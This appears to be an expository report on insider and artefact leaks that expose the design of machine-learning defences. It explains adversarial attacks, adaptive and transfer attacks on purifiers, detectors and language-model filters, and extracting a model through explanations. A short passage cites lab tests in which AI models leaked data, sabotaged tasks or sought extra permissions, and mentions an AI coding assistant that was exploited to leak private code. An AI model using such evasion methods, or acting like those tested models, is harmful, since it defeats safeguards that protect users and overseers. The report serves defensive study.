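# Insider threats to machine-learning defences: leaked designs, secret keys and threat models

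## Defences, attackers and what attackers know

A machine-learning defence is any training method, input cleaning, detector, ensemble or filter meant to stop people from deliberately fooling a learned system. Companies and researchers use such defences to protect image classifiers, malware and spam detectors, face recognition and language models. A defence can fail because its method is weak, or because an attacker learns how it works and designs an attack against it. The attacker may learn this from a member of staff, a log file, a shipped program or a component that other systems share. Explaining how this happens requires some terms that researchers use inconsistently.

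### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In a neural network, the function contains many adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It finds that direction from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

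The product is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, within set limits, so that a learned system errs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal condition. Take a natural input $x$ with true label $y$, a classifier $f$ and a measure $D$ of the distance between two inputs. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

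for some small $\epsilon$. In image work $D$ is often the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of $\epsilon = 4/255$ lets the attacker move each value by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. The condition rests on an assumption that changes this small leave the true class alone.

In *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, Wei and Liu (2020) ran eleven published attacks on a small picture of a horse. Their classifier, trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 image collection, labelled the original a horse with a confidence of 0.983. It labelled every altered copy either a bird or an airplane, in some cases with a confidence of 1.

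One of the standard attacks, projected gradient descent, is a short loop. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, take a small step that raises the loss, pull any pixel that has gone over budget back inside $\epsilon$, and repeat, often for ten or twenty rounds. It finds a bad input, though not necessarily the worst one. This matters for reading any number in the field. Carlini and colleagues define robustness by the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget,

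$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' : D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right],$$

and nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly. A reported accuracy under attack is therefore accuracy against the attacks that somebody tried, and a cleverer attack can only push it down.

The small-change condition is also a convenience of image research. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as he likes provided it still does its damage. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers a definition with no size limit and describes the small-change setting as a toy game, good for basic research but irrelevant to most practical purposes. Most of the measurements on leaked defences were made in this setting, so they are mainly evidence about image classifiers and apply to malware detectors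 or language-model filters only by analogy.

### Kinds of defence, and what one consists of

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, the defender generates adversarial examples and feeds them to the model with their correct labels. Wei and Liu compare this to a set of flu shots, one for each attack algorithm, that protect poorly against attacks outside the set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts adversarial training among the most promising approaches but notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

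Input cleaning, often called purification in papers, alters every input before it reaches the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The cleaning step may be JPEG compression, a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise from a picture. Wei and Liu report that a 2-by-2 median filter raised average accuracy under their eleven attacks from about 2% to 71.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.8% to 89.3%. However, the attacks targeted the classifier without the filter, so the result doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who takes the filter into account.

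A detector flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them, without trying to recover the right answer. An ensemble runs the same input through several models and combines or compares their answers, on the assumption that an input built to fool one model will not fool the others in the same way. Because some defences repair inputs and others only flag them, a common measure is the defence success rate, the share of attack inputs that a defence either classifies correctly or flags.

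Developers also place filter models around language models. These are separate classifiers that check a user's request before it reaches the main model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and block what the developer's policy forbids. NIST observes that attackers now target these safeguards against misuse.

Real defences mix these ingredients. Wei and Liu's system, XEnsemble, makes at least three cleaned copies of each input, passes them to a team of at least three models, compares the predictions, and raises an alert if agreement falls below a set level. The composition of a defence is everything somebody would need in order to rebuild it:

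- the components, here the cleaning methods, the checking models and the wider pool from which the system picks them;
- the order in which an input passes through them;
- the settings of each one, such as the filter's window size or the angle by which a cleaning step rotates the image (12 degrees in one version);
- the thresholds, above all the level of agreement below which the system flags an input;
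- the rule for any random choice, for instance whether the system picks a new team of models for every query.

Each of these can leak separately. Someone who knows that a company uses a median filter knows less than someone who also knows the filter's settings and the alert threshold.

### Threat models

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness without one.

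An untargeted attacker succeeds if the model makes any mistake, whereas a targeted attacker needs a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of a door controlled by face recognition. An attacker mistaken for a random stranger won't get in, so the attacker must pass for a specific person with access. In malware detection, the attacker wants only one kind of error, which is malicious software classified as harmless.

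Capabilities are what the attacker can do. NIST lists control over training data, labels, the model, its source code and the inputs at the time of use, plus query access, which lets the attacker submit inputs and read the answers. NIST reports that recent methods using query access alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

Goodfellow asks whether the attacker knows the model's task, learning algorithm, architecture and learned weights. He also asks whether the attacker can probe the model and, if so, whether it returns only a class or the probabilities as well. These questions all concern the model. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), which evaluates an ensemble with input cleaning, treats knowledge of the defence separately. It tracks whether the attacker knows the model architecture, model weights, defence strategy and defence parameters.

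Goodfellow also asks who moves first, which threat models often leave out. An attacker who commits to a method first usually loses, because the defender can train on the results. If the defender commits first, as anyone who deploys a defence does, the attacker can study the defence and react. Goodfellow gives this ability to react as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

### White-box, grey-box, black-box: knowledge of what?

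Researchers use three labels for the knowledge part of a threat model. A white-box attacker knows everything about some object, a black-box attacker knows nothing about it (though he may be able to query it), and a grey-box attacker knows part. The labels are ambiguous because sources define that object differently. In NIST's definitions it is the whole machine-learning system, and a white-box attacker's knowledge includes any protective measures. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines all three labels by knowledge of the neural network and does not mention a defence.

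Now take an attacker who holds every weight of the protected model and has never heard of the defence around it. To Wei and Liu this is a black-box threat. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, a study of image compression as a cleaning step, use the same label, and the scheme in *MagNet* (2017), an early defence against adversarial examples, also puts this attacker under black-box. But *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) and *PurSAMERE* (2026) all call him grey-box. The words left over then have to mean something else in each paper:

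| Work | Label for an attacker who has the model but not the defence | What the other label covers |
|---|---|---|
| *MagNet* | black-box | grey-box: knows everything about the defence except its trained parameters |
| Wei and Liu | black-box | grey-box: also knows part of the defence |
| Räber and colleagues | black-box | grey-box: can run the defence but cannot compute gradients through it |
| *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* | grey-box | black-box: builds the attack on a model, unaware of any defence |
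| *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* | grey-box | black-box: sees only the classifier's inputs and outputs |

The terms "grey-box" and "black-box" mean different things in different papers. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* also applies "grey-box" to the reverse case, an attacker who knows about the defence but not the model's architecture or weights. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box attacker knows neither the model nor whether any defence exists. This attacker is far weaker than Wei and Liu's black-box attacker, who can compute exact gradients on the protected model. Two papers can therefore both report success "against black-box attacks" when they have tested very different attackers.

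Goodfellow complained about this in 2018 and asked authors to specify the access they allow. The simplest repair is to say what each label refers to, as in "white-box to the model, black-box to the defence". This also shows what a leak changes. Stolen weights give the attacker knowledge of the model, while a design document that a contractor forwards to a friend gives knowledge of the defence. If an evaluation never varied the attacker's knowledge of the defence, it can't be used to estimate the damage from the leaked document.

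### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows how a defence works can build an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. If the defence compresses each image before classification and the compression step has no usable gradient, an ordinary gradient attack stalls. Räber and colleagues describe the standard response, in which the attacker runs the real compression when computing the classifier's answer but, when computing the gradient, either pretends that compression changed nothing or substitutes a small network trained to imitate it. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. These methods are not unusual, but they all require the attacker to know at least roughly what the defence does.

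A defence can become much weaker when the attacker knows about it. Wei and Liu's *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used web-shop pages to test defences for the images that software agents take in. An adaptive attack removed most of the robustness that two low-compute transformations, one of them JPEG compression, had shown against an attacker unaware of them. The paper's own system failed completely once the attacker knew all of its models.

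Räber and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on compression defences for a standard ImageNet photograph classifier and found that some held up better than others. At an attack budget of 4/255, the classifier's accuracy was 5.2% with JPEG. With a learned compressor called CRDR, it was 16.3% in the ordinary setting and 34.5% in a setting that fills in realistic detail. They argue that the invented detail protects the classifier and does not just hide the gradient. But accuracy in that setting fell to 8.0% at 16/255, and the results cover only the attacks they tried.

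Gradient masking is the classic way for a defence to look stronger than it is. The defence hides useful gradients from the attacker, but the model still misclassifies the same inputs. Carlini and colleagues conclude that tests with off-the-shelf attacks have very limited value, because their designers tuned them to earlier defences.

### Transfer

An attacker can often fool a model without seeing it, because adversarial examples transfer. An input built to fool one model frequently fools another that performs the same task. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task make some of the same mistakes. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its weights to craft an adversarial example, and sends that example to the target. Goodfellow distinguishes a substitute trained on the attacker's own data, where success depends partly on luck, from one trained to copy the target's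 answers to queries, where more effort produces a better copy.

How often an attack transfers to another model depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Wei and Liu built attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier and tried them on five others. With a simple one-step untargeted attack, between 35% and 44% of the examples transferred. With targeted attacks aimed at the class the model considered least likely, the rate was 12% at most and usually far lower. Attackers can improve their odds by fooling several substitute models at once. In an experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, a classifier not used in the attack had an accuracy between 0% and 6% on images built against four others.

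Defences can share weaknesses too. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attacks through one diffusion-based cleaner and sent them, unmodified, through other cleaners based on filtering, compression or diffusion. With a distortion budget of 4/255, untargeted attacks, which need only cause an error, succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, but most targeted attacks, which need to cause a specific error, almost never transferred. The attacker had no access to the target cleaner but did have the exact classifier behind it, which the researchers held fixed to isolate the cleaning step. They also caution that the 16/255 budget common in transfer studies inflates success, because distortion on that scale reduces accuracy by itself.

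Transfer is one reason why keeping a model private protects it less than its owner might hope. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) adds that the model may not stay private, because an insider can leak it or someone who owns a device that runs it can take the software apart. Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a key, a small secret value.

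## Insiders: people who know how a defence is built

Papernot's warning that an insider can leak a model also applies to the defence around it. The person who chose the cleaning step and the person who set the alert threshold can each describe their work to an outsider.

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, such as its information, networks and systems. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors, repair staff with a badge and the people who develop the organisation's products. The definition also covers former staff, and people who understand how a system works even if they can no longer log in to it.

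NIST's online glossary also defines an *insider* more narrowly, as an entity inside the security perimeter that is authorised to use system resources but uses them in a way the authorising party did not approve. By this definition, an engineer becomes an insider only by misusing access, and probably stops being one on leaving the company. The definition suits an administrator who watches a network for misuse, but it suits machine-learning defences badly, because an attacker who learns a detector's settings gains the same advantage whether or not the person who revealed them broke a rule.

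CISA's wording, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it covers anyone who has learned something about a company from its website. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) avoids this problem by adding the word "special" in "authorized access or special understanding". An insider to a machine-learning defence is therefore a person with authorised access to the organisation's systems or special knowledge of them, including contractors and people who have left the organisation.

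### How insiders come to disclose

CISA sorts insider threats mainly by intent. Some insiders mean harm, for gain or to settle a grievance. Others are negligent and ignore rules they know, and others make mistakes, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. With a spam filter, a malicious insider might sell the list of features that the filter checks. A negligent one might copy it into a private notes app because the approved app is slow, and another might email it to a customer by accident.

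A spammer who gets the list can use it equally well however it was leaked. Intent matters for prevention, though, because fear of prosecution may stop someone from selling the list but won't prevent a typing error.

CISA also describes collusion, in which outside criminals work with an insider. Deliberate disclosure of a defence would probably take this form most often, because a detector's settings are of little use to anyone who doesn't plan to get something past it.

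Permitted use of an AI tool can still be careless. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. An insider could upload a filter's design document in the same way without intending any harm.

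Contractors and vendors are insiders too, and a defence can involve many of them, such as a labelling firm, a consultant who tests the detector, and a cloud provider that hosts its code. Former staff are even harder to manage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, points out that people who leave may not recognise that what they remember is proprietary. Others may share it out of conviction, or to get ahead at a competitor.

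### Disclosure, tampering, theft and querying

Disclosure is easy to confuse with other attacks that involve insiders or secrets, but each gives the attacker something different and requires a different response from the defender.

| Event | What the attacker gains | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|
| An insider discloses the composition | Knowledge of the defence | Change the part that leaked |
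| An insider tampers with the model or its data | A system that behaves differently | Find and remove the alteration |
| Somebody steals the model's weights | Full knowledge of the model | Replace the model, or rely on a defence that survives the theft |
| An outsider infers the design by querying | An approximate picture of the model or defence | Limit or detect the queries |

In information security, tampering damages integrity, while disclosure damages confidentiality. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes among its examples Terry Childs, a San Francisco network engineer who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. That is sabotage, which doesn't require passing a secret to anyone. An insider who discloses a detector's composition leaves the detector unchanged, so it still passes every routine test, and the owner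 may not learn of the leak until strange inputs start getting through, if then. Restoring a clean backup, the usual remedy after tampering, doesn't help because someone else still has the information.

Stealing a detector's weights also gives the thief one component of the defence, though perhaps not the threshold or the order of the steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

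An outsider can learn about a model's design by querying it, without help from an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of attacks that recovered architecture details, parameters and decision boundaries from the answers of commercial prediction services. They also report that experts consulted for an earlier RAND study of model weights disagreed widely about how plausible such extraction was. A company that suspects a leak therefore can't assume that an insider disclosed the information.

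### What RAND asked its experts

The most detailed recent study of how technical know-how leaks from AI companies is the RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning novel techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. They adapted the framework from RAND's earlier report on protecting weights to cover knowledge that people can pass on by speaking.

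The main evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature on espionage and stolen intellectual property. Most workshop participants worked in security. The list of specialities includes four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks through human sources, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

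The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether an attacker of a given strength could use each route and whether defenders could mitigate it. The researchers pooled these answers into five-point scores, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where the proposed protection looked too weak or too strong. After drafting the framework, they asked the participants for corrections.

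The resulting catalogue contains 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting hold of an insight, in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from the report on weights. The researchers added six because insights, unlike weights, fit into a conversation or onto a whiteboard:

- former employees;
- elicitation, in which someone draws out information through apparently innocent talk;
- surveillance from outside a building;
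- surveillance from inside it;
- looking over somebody's shoulder at a screen;
- poisoned training data that makes a model stage or pass on secrets later.

The category for human sources has seven attack vectors, including bribery, extortion, seduction and planting a trained agent as a job candidate. Workshop participants consistently gave human sources the highest priority, though they worried less about expert spies than this list might suggest. The report singles out employees who inadvertently reveal information in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events, where technical controls can't help much.

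They also thought that some routes would work for the weakest attacker in the framework, a single person with a few days and up to $1,000. These included exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and former employees.

These ratings are judgements about feasibility. They don't measure how often anything leaks, and twenty people are too few to estimate a rate for an industry. Readers also can't check how far human sources outscored the other categories, because the appendix the report cites for the full scores deals with compartmentalisation instead.

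One of the few measured results the researchers cite for a human route is a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment on visual snooping at 46 companies in eight countries. Hired hackers obtained sensitive information by looking around in 91% of attempts, and 49% of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that offices leave sensitive information visible, but it provides little evidence about whether a passer-by would recognise an alert threshold or know what to do with one.

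Applying any of this to machine-learning defences is an inference, because the report studies know-how that makes AI systems better, such as attention architectures, optimisers and fine-tuning methods. It leaves out weights and raw datasets. Details of how a defence is built can leak in similar ways, because they are also held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, while an attacker may need little more than the ability to submit an input to exploit a leaked detector setting. The experts may therefore have had in mind a smaller group of dangerous recipients than the group that could exploit a leaked defence.

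### A threshold and a weights file

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect: its complexity and size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. They don't apply these properties to defences, but doing so shows how much the parts of a single defence can differ. Suppose a company's malware detector gives every file a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags anything above 0.7. The company wants to protect both that threshold and the detector's weights.

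| Property | The threshold of 0.7 | The weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | One number, which anyone can memorise | Far too many numbers for anyone to memorise |
| Access | Engineers who tune it, analysts who review alerts, perhaps a customer's support contact | People and programs that run or retrain the model |
| Medium and location | Configuration files, slides, chat messages and memory | A file, which the owner can confine to a few servers |
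| Observability | Outsiders may estimate it by seeing which files the detector flags | Answers to queries carry some information about it |

The threshold is harder to keep secret than the weights on every row except perhaps the last. The second security level in the earlier RAND report includes a rule that companies keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. A similar rule can't protect the threshold, because an analyst who has seen it on a dashboard every morning for two years will remember it.

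Knowing that the limit is 0.7 helps an attacker more if he also has a copy of the detector, because he can then score files in private and know exactly how low a file must score to pass. If he can't compute the suspicion score, he learns only where the limit is. The two leaks together are worse than either alone, which is an argument for not giving the same people both the limit and the detector.

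The threshold has one advantage over the insights in RAND's study. Its owner can change it, whereas nobody can make a competitor forget a training method. But changing the threshold affects accuracy, because a lower one flags more harmless files and a higher one lets more malware through. A key is meant to be a more convenient secret, one the owner can replace without affecting accuracy.

### Where insiders rank among attackers

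RAND's framework sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can commit to a single operation. The lowest class is an amateur with $1,000. The highest is one of the most capable states running a top-priority operation, with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Insiders are in the third class, along with organised cybercrime groups that might use ten experienced professionals for several months on a budget of up to $1 million.

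The original framework groups insiders with criminal gangs because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment, but it acknowledges that the specific measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled analyst doesn't have ten colleagues or a million dollars, but does have access, so measures that keep out a criminal gang may not stop a company's own staff.

Not every insider is a mid-level threat. A foreign intelligence service can train an agent for years before the agent applies for a job, combining an insider's access with a state's resources. The RAND report treats planted operatives as a problem for its top two security levels and concedes that they are difficult to detect even at those levels.

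### Limiting who knows what

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number and includes the measures of the levels below it. They present the levels as benchmarks drawn from expert opinion and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. The measures against insiders build up as follows.

| Level | Measures against insiders | Cost to the organisation |
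|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly name the know-how | Small |
| 2 | Need-to-know sharing, access by role, security training, exit procedures | Low compared with the benefit |
| 3 | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable limits on how people work |
| 4 | Two-person access, separate encryption keys for each compartment, exit searches, reporting of relationships, travel rules | Reshapes the organisation and needs long preparation |
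| 5 | Government-style clearance, staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site | Severe restrictions, years of preparation and perhaps government help |

**Compartmentalisation** means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The researchers call it the central principle of protecting insights, and the experts strongly agreed. In the researchers' example, an invented employee, Dr Chen, prepares training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Dr Chen asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary that answers her question without the recipe.

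Level 3 replaces good manners with formal controls. Each team's material has a codeword and a list of the people allowed to see it. A member of the recipe team writes a cleaned-up summary and sends it through a logged channel, and the monitoring software raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and an officer reviews the summary before two people carry it over on removable media.

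The same scheme could cover a defence if one team knew the cleaning steps, another the checking models and a third the thresholds. An insider on any one team could then reveal only part of the composition. But Dr Chen's question takes longer to answer at every level, and defences have an extra difficulty because testers need to know the composition to design adaptive attacks. If a company hides the design from its own testers, their results will make the defence look stronger than it is. At least a few people therefore need the full picture, and they are the most useful insiders to an attacker.

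**Vetting** becomes serious at level 3, with background checks on new staff in sensitive roles. Level 4 adds a duty to disclose relationships that could expose someone to pressure, and level 5 adds government-style clearance. Background checks may turn up a history of fraud or an undisclosed employer, but they can't predict that an honest engineer will say too much at a conference dinner, which was the kind of leak that worried RAND's experts. Training, which starts at level 2, addresses that problem more directly.

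**Logged access** records who opened which document. This discourages people who expect an investigation and narrows the search after a leak, but it does not itself stop anyone from leaking. Level 4 adds canary traps, in which the owner gives different people slightly different versions of a document and waits to see which version appears outside. This could backfire for a defence, since an engineer given a deliberately wrong filter setting may build something that fails.

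Level 3 also calls for software that learns how each employee normally behaves and reports deviations. In *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025) trained a neural network to reconstruct the activity logs of innocent users. The network reconstructed ordinary sessions accurately and unusual ones poorly, so they used the reconstruction errors to pick out suspects. In their largest test, with 210 innocent users and 174 malicious ones, the best version missed one malicious user and wrongly flagged 12 innocent ones (5.7%).

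Almost half the people in that test were guilty, a far higher share than in an ordinary workplace. In another test, with 120 innocent users and five malicious ones, the system caught all five but also accused seven innocent people, so seven of its 12 accusations were wrong. At the 5.7% rate, a company with 1,000 honest employees would have to investigate about 57 of them. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin also used synthetic logs from an imaginary organisation, so the system could perform worse on real staff. Logs also don't record what employees say outside work.

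Two-person access, a level 4 measure, stops any individual from opening the most sensitive material alone. It works well for documents and systems, but it protects much less against people who already know the contents. It also requires a second person to be available whenever the first has a task to do.

**Exit procedures** are comparatively cheap. When somebody leaves, the company withdraws their access, recovers their devices, asks them to confirm that no data remains in personal accounts, and reminds them of any continuing obligations. These steps cover files, but the person may also remember a detector's composition, and only the confidentiality agreement protects that. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA's revision of September 2026 added guidance on departures that go badly, when the person has both a grievance and fresh knowledge.

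RAND's experts agreed about the basic measures at the first two levels and the importance of personnel security, but disagreed about the expensive measures. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence services thought them essential against states. Both groups largely accepted that measures that slow down research would work, but participants disagreed about whether protecting the secret justified the harm to research.

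Levels 4 and 5 will rarely make sense for a defence. Even if a company kept its spam filter's settings in a shielded building, spammers would still learn something from how the filter handles each email. Level 2 is almost always worth having. Whether to go on to level 3 depends on how much protection the company would lose if the defence's composition leaked, which the RAND report doesn't measure.

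### Known disclosures

The RAND report includes one recent case from the technology industry under former employees. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice announced an expanded indictment of a Chinese national over an alleged plan to steal proprietary AI technology. Prosecutors said the defendant, an employee of a major US technology firm, uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a technology company.

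Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't describe the material as part of a defence. The case supports the general concern that someone with legitimate access can copy technical material and then leave, but it offers no evidence that a disclosure helped anyone evade a classifier or filter.

Many of the other human cases in this literature come from government. Pistillo and colleagues list Edward Snowden, a contractor with access to classified material at the US National Security Agency, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention Montes, who was recruited for her political views, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who was motivated by money. These cases show that vetting and clearance can fail. But the secrets involved were much more valuable to a foreign state than the window size of a median filter, so the cases are a poor guide to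 how often a contractor on a moderation project leaks details of a defence.

SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had an insider-related data loss within 18 months. That figure covers all kinds of data, so it can't be used to estimate how often details of machine-learning defences leak.

It would be hard to gather good evidence that a defence failed because an insider leaked information about it. An investigator would have to establish what the insider revealed, find inputs that exploited it, and show that those inputs would have failed without the leak. The victim would then have to publish the result, which would tell other attackers what the first one learned. Public cases could therefore understate the problem by an unknown amount. Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty by giving the attacker the secret and measuring the change in accuracy.

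### Four borderline cases

An engineer who leaves a company and remembers the design of its defence is an insider under CISA's definition, which includes people who had access in the past, even if the engineer took no files. The risk continues after access ends because the engineer's knowledge stays accurate until the company changes the defence.

A contract annotator who labels examples of permitted and forbidden content for a language-model filter is also an insider, because the annotator has authorised access to the labelling guide. The guide sets out what the developer permits and forbids, but the annotator may know nothing about the filter's models, thresholds or order of checks. An attacker who obtained the guide would have partial knowledge of the defence, known in threat models as grey-box knowledge. A company that treated the annotator and the filter's chief designer as the same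 threat would restrict the wrong person.

Reading a published paper doesn't make someone an insider, since everyone can read it. Its authors may well be insiders if they know things that they left out. Even a small disclosure can help an attacker. Suppose a paper describes ten cleaning methods and a member of staff mentions that the company uses the fourth. The technical details were already public, but an attacker who hears the remark learns which ones matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly exclude public machine-learning knowledge from their definition unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation.

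The hardest case is the AI coding assistant, which companies give broad access to their code so that it can suggest useful completions. If the assistant can read files that its user can't, it may show the user a restricted one, including the source code of a detector. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this as an attack vector and cite CamoLeak, a vulnerability in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private repositories. Researchers demonstrated it in 2025.

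CISA's definition covers only persons, so it excludes an AI assistant. NIST's refers to an "entity" inside the perimeter, which could include one. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat AI models with privileged access as insider risks, because most official definitions date from a time when only people could hold such access. They point to laboratory tests in which models leaked information, sabotaged tasks or tried to gain extra permissions, but accept that behaviour in a contrived test doesn't mean models will do the same in ordinary use. Their memo, which concerns government agencies and contractors, claims that human and AI insider risks are "functionally indistinguishable". This goes further than the evidence. Unlike a person, a model can't take a job with a competitor, and its owner can withdraw its access and be sure it has kept nothing, unless someone trained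 it on the files.

Calling an assistant an insider adds little if it only displays what it can read. The person who asked the question now knows the design, and the practical fix is to give the assistant no more access than its user has. RAND's level 4 goes further and forbids developers who work with sensitive material from using assistants that send data to an outside vendor. Pistillo and colleagues have a stronger case for calling an assistant an insider if it can act on its own and send files elsewhere, because it may then disclose them without anyone choosing to or even noticing.

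## Logs, shipped code and shared components

A company can reveal the composition of its defence even if no employee discloses it, and background checks don't prevent this. An exposed artefact is a log, file, program, message or document from which outsiders can learn how a defence works. These artefacts usually exist for sensible reasons. Engineers want diagnostic logs, customers want to know why a filter blocked their mail, and a detector that protects a laptop often has to run on the laptop.

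A shared component is a model, library, dataset or service that the defence uses and others can also obtain. An attacker can study it elsewhere, even if the company has leaked nothing.

### What a service reveals through its answers

Outsiders can learn about a model by querying it, and some services make this easier by also explaining why the model gave its answer. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit these explanations. An explanation may rank the features that mattered most, or it may be a counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a slightly higher income.

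They found that "black-box" is ambiguous here too, because researchers used it both for services that return only a label and for services that return the model's exact gradient. They therefore separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the deployed system returns (interface disclosure).

A simple detector shows why the difference matters. Suppose it computes a linear score,

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

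where each number in $w$ sets how strongly one feature counts. The gradient of this score with respect to the input is $w$ itself. If the service returns the gradient as an explanation, one query reveals every weight in $w$, although nobody has stolen a file. For a two-layer network with $h$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, Oksuz and colleagues cite a result by Milli and colleagues that about $h \log h$ gradient queries are enough under certain assumptions, whereas learning from labels takes at least on the order of $dh$. The number of label queries therefore grows with the size of the input, but the number of gradient queries doesn't. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues built a copy that reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

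The review identifies five routes by which an attacker obtains an explanation. They carry over to defences fairly directly:

| Route | Equivalent for a defence | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A filter reports its score or reason | Coarser answers and query limits |
| The attacker derives it from ordinary answers | Someone infers the important features from what the filter blocks | Protecting the ordinary answers as well |
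| Someone else's copy gets out | A customer forwards a report that contains scores | Access control and short retention |
| The attacker has privileged access | An engineer's debugging output | Restricted roles |
| The owner publishes a lasting artefact | A released program or simplified model | Review before release, since nobody can recall it |

Switching off explanations blocks only the first route, and protecting one output can leave another exposed. The review describes MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a model's confidence scores to hide which records the model trained on. Attackers who used the feature-importance explanations instead still scored between 0.872 and 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

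These studies deal with copying models and exposing private data, and the review leaves out ordinary adversarial examples. A better copy should help someone who wants to evade a detector, but the review doesn't measure by how much. It does give a sensible way to measure what any extra output costs the defender:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

$M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ is the ordinary answer, $e$ is the extra output, $K$ is what the attacker already knows, and $Q$ is the number of queries. A comparison must keep everything except $e$ the same. Many published comparisons don't, because they introduce a better attack algorithm along with the explanation, so their reported improvements overstate what the explanation contributed.

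### Scores, reason codes and logs

Developers need a record of why a filter blocked something so they can repair the filter, but that record leaks information if it reaches outsiders. PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Model Outputs* reproduces an entry from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE. According to the entry, logs and service responses may contain class scores that the system doesn't need to function and that its designers never meant users to see.

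Suppose a company checks every uploaded message with a keyword list, then a small classifier, then a larger one. Its reply to a blocked message could take several forms:

| Reply | What an outsider learns | Who would miss the detail |
|---|---|---|
| "Not accepted" | Some check blocked the message | Nobody, as it contains none |
| "Not accepted, score 0.83" | How confident the classifier was | Analysts who tune the threshold |
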